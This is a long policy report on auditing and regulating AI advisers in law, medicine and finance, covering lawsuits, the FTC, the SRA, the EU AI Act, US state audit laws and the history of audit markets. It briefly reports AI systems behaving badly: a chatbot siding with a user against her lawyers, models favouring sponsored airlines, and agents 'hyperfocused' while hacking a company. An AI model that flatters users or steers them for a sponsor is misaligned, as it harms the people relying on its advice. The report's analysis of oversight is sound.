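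Courts applied the ban on unlicensed legal practice to software long before chatbots. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in wills and leases, was practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature exempted software that clearly states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. Neither version of the law required the program to produce sound wills.

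Nippon Life's lawsuit over Graciela Dela Torre's use of ChatGPT raises the same issue. According to Kalish, the insurer sued under Illinois's older law against unlicensed practice, though the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law looks like a better fit. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to end the case, arguing that responsibility lies with the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. The case was still pending in October.

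OpenAI argues both that ChatGPT gives more people access to justice and that a program that predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a settlement. Nippon replies that the intent was OpenAI's, through the way it trained the model. It also notes that OpenAI, in a report on an incident in which AI agents hacked another company, described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI's two arguments are inconsistent. They may be compatible, since a law book also helps people go to court without intending anything, though a book, unlike ChatGPT, can't take a particular woman's side against her lawyers.

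The court can rule for either side without deciding whether ChatGPT's legal advice is any good. The ban depends on who gives the advice, not on its quality, so an excellent audit result would be no defence. A chatbot that had correctly told Dela Torre her case was permanently closed would arguably have been practising law as much as one that encouraged her to reopen it.

New state laws mostly deal with what chatbots claim to be. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and several of these stop a chatbot from posing as a mental health professional. Colorado's also covers attorneys (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, companies there may not state that a chatbot's output comes from certain licensed professionals, is endorsed by them or is equivalent to their services (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational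 Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). The summary of an earlier version also covered "implying" it, but the summary of the final act omits that word. Neither version would have helped Dela Torre unless ChatGPT or OpenAI had told her that its advice was as good as a lawyer's.

A New York bill would regulate the advice itself. It would bar chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed professional may give, and let users sue, according to the law firm Dechert. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The objection is fair, since even lawyers disagree about the boundary. The bill has been with the Senate's Rules Committee since 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*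 (2025).

### The robot lawyer that no lawyer had tested

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". It offered to generate legal documents and give advice, and claimed it could adequately substitute for a human lawyer's expertise. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against the company.

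The FTC said DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired any attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. In its complaint, as quoted by Gizmodo, the agency added that employees had not tested the documents and advice that most of those features produced.

The FTC also challenged DoNotPay's claims that it could check a small business's website for breaches of federal and state law using only the owner's email address, and that a general subscription came with features that it lacked. DoNotPay's website carried a favorable quote attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that, according to Gizmodo, came from a site where high school students post their own articles.

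DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order required the company to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It also bars the company from claiming that a product performs like a human professional unless it has evidence.

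An audit before launch would have exposed the problem as soon as the auditor asked for test results. But the order only requires DoNotPay to have evidence for its claims about its product, not to test the product. The company could comply by dropping the word "lawyer" and selling the same documents. Developers of medical devices can likewise reduce the evidence they need by claiming less.

### A law firm made of software

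In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law before its launch. It was the first firm to provide its services entirely through an AI system. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, founded the firm with a quantum physicist.

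Approval took eight months, and Young told the Law Gazette that the SRA had put him "through a grilling". The regulator wanted to know how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential, guard against conflicts of interest and manage invented content. It also set conditions:

- the system may not propose case law;
- it may take a step only after the client approves it;
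- named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's standards.

The firm must also carry insurance, and its launch phase included extra monitoring and supervision, according to Solicitors Journal's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*.

The SRA reviewed loyalty and confidentiality as well as competence before the firm took its first client. This review is the closest thing in the three professions to the audit that ZwillGen proposed. Unlike that audit, it approved a firm and its procedures, and the SRA's public account of the decision gives no error rate for the software. The conditions also exclude the hardest tasks instead of testing the software on them. The ban on proposing case law prevents the system from inventing cases, and works much like UpDoc's fixed dosing rules.

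Garfield also doesn't advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. That avoids a lot of bad advice, but it also means a client won't learn from the software that her claim is hopeless. If the firm earns money from each letter and court form, it has a small incentive to let her carry on. An auditor could test the system with invented debts that the client clearly can't recover and count how many end in a claim.

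Garfield needed the SRA's approval because it helps conduct litigation, one of a short list of activities that English law reserves for authorised people. Ordinary legal advice isn't on the list, so a general chatbot can advise someone in England about the same debt without the SRA's approval.

### Utah and Arizona open the door

Utah's Supreme Court has run a "sandbox" since 2020, in which approved companies can offer services that would otherwise break the rules on unauthorised practice or on who may own a law firm. Companies apply before they start, then report data on their services and complaints. The programme checks whether clients get a wrong or unsuitable legal result, fail to use their rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy a legal service they don't need. The last check is partly a test of the company's loyalty to its clients.

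*Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, reports that the number of services grew from 612 to more than 76,000. Three audits of service quality found no material or substantial harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. The complaint data were consistent with these findings.

These results are encouraging about letting in new kinds of provider, but they are weak evidence about software working alone. The audits focused on companies in the programme's "moderate innovation" category, and the share of delivery models involving lawyers rose from 72% to 79%. Complaints are also a poor way to detect legal mistakes. If one service in 1,000 did serious harm, and one harmed client in 20 realised it and complained, there would be 76 harmed clients among the 76,000 and about four complaints. This makes the audits more important, because a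 lawyer reading the file can find a mistake the client never noticed.

Since 2021, Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms if the business gets a licence and appoints a lawyer responsible for compliance. That makes it easier for a technology company to own a law firm, but the licence covers the business and the people behind it, not the accuracy of its software.

| | Bar admission and discipline | FTC action | SRA approval of Garfield.Law | Utah sandbox |
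|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person wants to practise; later, a complaint | A suspect advertising claim | A firm applies | A company applies |
| Who checks | Bar examiners, then disciplinary bodies and courts | A public regulator | The profession's regulator | An office created by the state's Supreme Court |
| Criteria | Knowledge, character and professional rules | Whether the company has evidence for its claims | The rules for law firms | Harm to clients |
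| Access | Exam answers and personal history; client files after a complaint | Legal power to demand documents | The owners and their procedures | Regular data, complaints and samples of work |
| Who pays | Applicants and lawyers | Taxpayers | The applicant and the profession, through fees | Mainly fees and grants |
| After failure | No licence, or loss of it | Repayments and limits on advertising | No authorisation | No entry, or removal |
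| Loyalty | Conflict rules for people, not software | Only if the company misleads customers about it | Safeguards against conflicts | Partly, through unnecessary purchases |

### Should a chatbot sit the bar exam?

Nippon concedes in its complaint that ChatGPT can pass a bar examination but objects that no state has admitted it to practice, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*. If the exam is good enough for people, it seems natural to use it as an audit criterion for machines. It has a pass mark and decades of use, and the public understands it.

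Even the scores are hard to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a bar exam score around the 90th percentile. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 48th percentile overall, and the 15th on the essays, among people who passed. Today's models are much stronger, so the bigger problem now is that it is unclear what a pass would prove.

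The multiple-choice part of the exam that most states have used contains 200 questions. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, and human candidates can get about a third of the questions wrong and still pass. That many errors is tolerable for people because a new lawyer can look things up, ask a colleague or turn down a case. But the exam doesn't penalise guessing, and auditors should worry about an adviser that guesses confidently. Old questions and model answers are widely available, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

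The exam also supplies all the relevant facts, whereas clients leave things out or don't know which facts matter. It doesn't test loyalty either, and a model could answer every question on the separate ethics test correctly and still send users to whichever law firm pays its deployer. For people, the exam is one safeguard among several, including character review and disciplinary boards, which a chatbot that passed would still lack. Failing the exam would be a good reason to keep a general legal chatbot off the market, but passing it would be only weak evidence that the chatbot should be allowed on.

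A more useful exam would start from Dela Torre's question. The auditor could invent several hundred clients who suspect their lawyers of misleading them. Half would have signed a release like hers, and their lawyers would be right that the case is over. The other half would have lawyers who were covering up a missed deadline. A good adviser would ask to see the release or the court's order before taking sides. A chatbot that agreed with every client would be right only about the second half.

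## General laws that require or organise AI audits

No professional regulator makes a developer run a test like that before release. A general AI law could, because it applies whether or not the software counts as a medical device, an investment adviser or a lawyer. Several such laws now exist in Europe and the United States, and some explicitly require or regulate audits. But most of them cover institutions' decisions about people, such as whom to hire, or catastrophes, such as a major cyberattack, rather than advice to a client.

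### Europe's conformity assessment

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in fields such as hiring, education and policing.

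The provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. For AI, the requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

For most categories in Annex III, the provider assesses itself, which makes the assessment a first-party check. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out how the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as documented. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require a notified body,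 and even their providers may assess themselves if they have fully applied the official European standards.

The EU's legislators limited outside assessment for an initial period because, according to the Act's preamble, existing certifiers knew about product safety and the risks in Annex III are of a different kind. That is reasonable, since someone who can inspect a pacemaker may not know how to tell whether a credit model treats immigrants unfairly. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. They have little reason to build that capacity while nobody has to buy the assessments.

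Medical devices already had notified bodies. If a company sells an AI symptom checker for diagnosis, the notified body that reviews it as a device will also check it against the AI Act. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to require providers to follow the device procedure when a product is both a regulated device and on the Annex III list. Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients, so the provider of a triage chatbot sold as a medical device can't avoid the notified body by claiming the right to assess its own product.

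### Deciding about people and advising them

Annex III includes some uses close to professional advice. It lists credit scoring, as well as risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). According to a summary by the software consultancy INNOQ, it also lists AI that helps courts determine facts and law. It does not list investment advice or private legal advice.

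The result is a little strange. The high-risk list includes a bank's model for estimating whether a customer will repay a loan and an insurer's pricing model, but not a chatbot in the bank's app that recommends the loan or one that recommends the insurer's policies. A legal research tool is high-risk when a judge uses it to decide a case, but not when the lawyers in the case use it to advise their clients.

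The European Commission makes a similar distinction for public benefits. The list includes systems that evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential assistance, but not systems that suggest suitable support services and fill in the person's application, because these don't evaluate eligibility.

There is some logic to this, since a customer can ignore advice but not a bank's refusal. But people go to advisers because they can't judge the matter themselves, which is largely why fiduciary law exists. A person whose chatbot wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify for a benefit may never apply, and will end up no better off than if an official had refused her. Other EU law regulates investment firms and the suitability of their advice, but doesn't require an outside body to test their software before launch.

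Intended purpose is also a problem for general chatbots. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that if a system's broad intended purpose includes one high-risk use, the whole system is high-risk. A developer that advertised its chatbot for scoring borrowers would therefore bring the entire product under the high-risk rules, though it could mostly avoid this by not advertising the chatbot for that use.

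If another company turns the chatbot into a credit scorer, that company becomes the provider and has to do the assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must then supply technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give targeted access for testing. An auditor working for a clinic or a law firm would want the same things from the developer of a rented model. But the original developer can avoid these duties by including one sentence in its terms of service that clearly specifies that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

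### The dates have moved

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, device law continues to apply without the Act's extra requirements.

The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. A bank preparing to assess its own credit model can now look up how to organise the work, but the other standards are still in development. There was a case for waiting, because an assessment without agreed criteria would have meant little.

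If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without an assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A credit-scoring program launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without one. This exemption should be less useful to companies whose products depend on language models, which developers replace every few months, but only if the authorities treat a new model as a significant change.

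The rules for medical AI may change again. When the European Commission (2025) proposed to revise device law, it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act's list of product laws where the AI requirements apply to manufacturers through the sector's own legislation. The July 2026 amendments left devices where they were. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes a different compromise, which lets the Commission lift AI Act requirements that a sector's law already matches. Neither change would remove the notified body's review of the device itself.

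### New York City's outside audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use software to score job candidates or employees seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The law does not cover AI advisers in medicine, law or finance, but it is the only law in this section with a few years of evidence of how it works in practice.

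The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the software recommends 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 36 of 150 female applicants (24%). The impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8, so women are 80% as likely as men to be recommended. The auditor calculates the same ratios for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can keep using the software if it publishes the figure, although it may be liable under discrimination law. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the software picks people who can do the job.

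For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The 373 employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, and they don't have to disclose their decision. If 100 of the 391 employers used covered software, 18% of those published an audit, but if only the 18 that published audits used it, every covered employer complied. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one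 that the law doesn't cover.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, and three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place.

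Better-trained helpline staff would have fixed only part of this. A rejected applicant usually can't tell that software ranked her, so she doesn't know she may have grounds to complain. The client of a disloyal financial adviser is in the same position, so an audit law for AI advisers couldn't rely on complaints either. It would also need a trigger that outsiders can see, such as a product's public release. If New York had made every large employer file a short statement on whether it used covered software, the students could at least have counted the employers that reported using it but published nothing.

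### California starts with the auditors

California legislators have tried repeatedly to require AI audits. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists bills whose early versions required them. One was SB 503, on biased AI in health care, but later versions dropped the requirement for outside audits. At the time of the analysis, California had not enacted any bill requiring independent AI audits. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing profession barely existed, and that nobody had decided who was qualified to audit or what standards auditors should follow.

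California enacted two laws in September 2026 that respond to this objection by organising the auditors first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor that the state designates as an expert in the risks of AI. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements for applicants and decide how it will select, suspend or remove IVOs. Applicants must show technical expertise and describe the tests they plan to use. IVOs must be independent of the companies they assess. Those companies can pay them at market rates, but the amount can't depend on the result.

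The law explicitly states that no developer or deployer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

Early drafts of the bill would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification. In one version summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private certifiers would have approved AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone who sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person could still have won by producing enough evidence of carelessness. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, *SB 813* (2025), described the bill more bluntly as providing "civil immunity" for certified AI.

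The bill's author dropped the presumption when rewriting the bill around a state commission on AI standards, and later amendments removed the commission too. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm. A developer can tell a jury that its medical chatbot passed an audit, and the jury can decide how much weight to give that. Without the presumption, a cautious developer has much less to gain from an audit, whether or not a certificate should protect a company from lawsuits.

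The final version also specifies less about what an audit must cover. The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed would have required the commission to write standards for safety, efficacy and reliability. These would have considered whether the risk was appropriate for the system's purpose and the people it affected, which would have suited a chatbot for patients. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about health care, finance and every other field. That was a fair point, but the enacted law makes doctors, lawyers and financial planners optional members of its working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and specialists in AI safety.

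Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could examine the same medical chatbot quite differently. One might test it on 3,000 patient cases, while the other might read the developer's risk plan. In either case, the developer could truthfully advertise that a state-designated organisation had assessed the chatbot. The agency could prevent this by setting demanding criteria.

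Loyalty isn't among the required criteria, although the committee had seen a good example of disloyal software. In the 1980s, American Airlines supplied travel agents with a booking program that listed its own flights first, even when they were longer or cost more. After an audit uncovered this, the airline's president told Congress that the preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system in the first place". Forty years later, the language models in the flight experiments favoured sponsored airlines in much the same way, and an IVO could assess one of these models without testing for this bias.

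### A register of auditors

The second law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of them by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An early draft set the start date in 2027. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* explains that the bill was meant to identify reliable auditors in case a future law requires audits.

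Registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, may not audit their own work, and must say in each report what they didn't assess and where they lacked access. This last duty is valuable because a reader could learn, for instance, that the auditor of a legal chatbot never saw its system prompt. But under the law, only the audited company receives the report, and no one has to publish it.

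To register, auditors describe their services and procedures, list any certifications and pay a fee, but they don't sit an exam. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem.

The independence rules became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature:

| | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned, along with seeking or negotiating for one, while the person is working on the audit |
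| Auditing a former employer | Banned for 12 months | Banned for 12 months only for people who had a material role in what the audit covers |

An auditor could therefore give a bank's chatbot a favourable report and ask the bank for a job days later. The 12-month ban would have made it harder to hint at such an arrangement during the audit. It may have been dropped because it would also have made auditing a less attractive career when auditors are already too few, but a ban of three or six months would have kept some of the protection. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards.

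Many useful audits of AI advisers may not be "covered" audits, which the law defines as those that assess controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. If a hospital hires a consultant to count how many emergencies its chatbot misses, the consultant probably doesn't have to register unless California law requires the hospital to control that error. The same goes for an auditor who runs a paired test on a brokerage's commissions, if no state law requires the brokerage to remove any bias the test finds. The law may therefore let anyone perform the audits that come closest to testing care and loyalty.

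### Illinois audits the biggest developers

Illinois went further than California by requiring outside audits. Fox-Sowell reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version the legislature passed requires developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law.

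The auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need. They must describe significant departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and disclose their own conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

An auditor with that much access to OpenAI could learn a lot about how the company tests ChatGPT. But the audit concerns catastrophes, and the law's definition of a catastrophe doesn't include a chatbot giving a thousand people bad advice about their pensions. OpenAI could pass every year even if ChatGPT told people like Graciela Dela Torre that their lawyers were deceiving them. The audit is also yearly and covers the company rather than each model, so new models can reach the public between audits without an outside check.

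The EU has a similar arrangement for the most powerful general-purpose models. Its voluntary code of practice generally calls for outside evaluators and focuses mainly on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. That focus is sensible for the largest developers, but these audits don't cover ordinary mistakes in medical, legal or financial advice.

### Colorado and Washington

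Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applied more directly to the professions. It covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about access to health care, lending, insurance and legal services, or about their cost and terms. These were again decisions about clients. Software used to decide whether a law firm would take someone's case could have fallen under the act, but giving that client bad advice afterwards would not by itself have brought software under it.

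Colorado's AI act would have required many deployers to assess their systems for discrimination every year, either themselves or through an outsider. The state postponed the act's start to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026. The replacement relies mainly on telling people when automated systems influence important decisions about them and on explaining unfavourable decisions. Those rights may help someone whose loan application is rejected, but the law doesn't require an outside audit before an AI adviser takes its first client.

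The most ambitious federal audit proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Assembly committee, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to engage one twice a year. The IVOs would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would check compliance and judge whether a developer's safety plans were adequate. The centre could refer problems to the attorney general.

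This would be tougher than SB 813, but it is aimed at the same few companies as the Illinois law. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party tests that could block a model's release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Even these tests would not block a model whose only fault was poor medical advice.

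The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senator Ron Wyden reintroduced in 2025, would cover a wider range of companies. It would require them to assess automated systems used in critical decisions, including those about health care, financial services and legal services, and report to the FTC. The companies would do the assessments themselves. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

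### Which advisers need an outside check before release

| AI adviser | EU AI Act and device law | Local Law 144, the California laws, and the Illinois and Colorado acts |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or triage software sold as a medical device | Usually a notified body | No outside check required |
| General chatbot that people ask about symptoms | None, if the developer claims no medical purpose | In Illinois, a yearly audit of the largest developers, for catastrophic risks only |
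| Credit-scoring model | Self-assessment from December 2027 | No outside check required |
| Insurance pricing model (life and health) | Self-assessment from December 2027 | No outside check required |
| Investment adviser | Not listed | No outside check required |
| Legal research tool for judges | Self-assessment from December 2027 | No outside check required |
| Legal adviser for the public | Not listed | No outside check required |

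Only one row of the table includes a compulsory outside check of the adviser itself before release, and device law already required that check before the AI Act existed. The professions' own rules add the FDA's review of some medical software and the occasional authorisation of a firm like Garfield.Law. Nearly all legal and financial advice from software, and most medical advice from software, falls outside these checks. The developer of a general chatbot can volunteer for an audit of the chatbot's advice, but it then chooses the auditor, agrees on what the auditor will examine, and usually decides whether anyone else can read the report.

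## How auditors are chosen, paid and supervised

In most industries, as in AI, the audited company picks its auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Auditors may therefore lose clients by reporting problems and gain them by being known as lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

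The latest commitment asked of AI companies is in an accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026, which calls on large developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from strict qualifications, but she is right that two developers could meet this commitment with audits of very different rigour.

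### The audit of company accounts

Accountants have worked on this problem the longest. An auditor of company accounts checks samples of invoices, contracts and bank balances, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position. "Material" means large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee, and doesn't cover whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying. An auditor of a symptom chatbot could give a similarly limited opinion, for example that the chatbot makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 consultations of a stated kind.

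After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required companies that sold securities to the public to file accounts that included an independent accountant's opinion. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked the accountants' spokesman, Arthur Carter, who audited the auditors, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." For most of the next seventy years, the profession largely policed itself.

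Enron, a Texan energy company, hid debts in partnerships it controlled and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. When Andersen's partners discussed in February 2001 whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards, Enron complained about an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of its methods, and Andersen took him off Enron's work.

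Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which moved the hiring of auditors from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays them. The act also banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for their audit clients. The partner in charge of an audit must be replaced after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't require this.

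### What the overseer has found

The same act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that works under the SEC. It sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Public companies and brokers fund it through a levy. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

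The PCAOB's most-watched figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion. At the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), this rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, twenty years after Enron, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so the share among all audits may be lower. A company's accounts can also be correct even if the audit was poor.

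The fall to 8% may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that the earlier trend would have led to about 17%, and that the PCAOB hasn't explained the rest of the drop. Ellis (2026) reports that the PCAOB's leadership has turned over and its budget has shrunk under pressure from the Trump administration. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed enforcement actions against auditors in 2025 before the chair left in July and five afterwards. But inspectors still faulted about a third of the audits they examined at the two next-largest firms.

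When auditors' inspection marks improve, outsiders can't easily tell whether the auditors got better or the inspectors became more lenient. An overseer of AI auditors could check by giving its inspectors a few old audit files each year without telling them which ones were old. If the same files started getting better marks, the inspectors would have become more lenient.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

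The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

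Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

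- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

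Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' figures (73%) fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

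Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Most audit firms already knew how to take a reading, and those that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring better people.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered closures or cut off utilities mainly when a plant was many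 times over.

An AI audit could have the same limited effect. If a regulator acts only on disastrous scores, a developer whose chatbot misses one emergency in 20 may have no reason to improve it, even if the auditor is honest.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors. The experiment also covered only one industry in one state, where a second engineer could measure the same chimney.

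Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks each plant's auditor, auditors and officials have no say in the choice, and the plant pays a fixed fee. Polluters therefore still pay for the audits, but they can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

### Two certificates that failed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French maker of the breast implants mentioned in the section on medicine, chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to certify its quality system and review its design file. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined PIP's business records or the implants themselves. The design file described an approved medical gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone, which staff hid before the visits.

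French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Several hundred thousand women had received PIP's implants. An auditor could have found the fraud in the invoices, since the company bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

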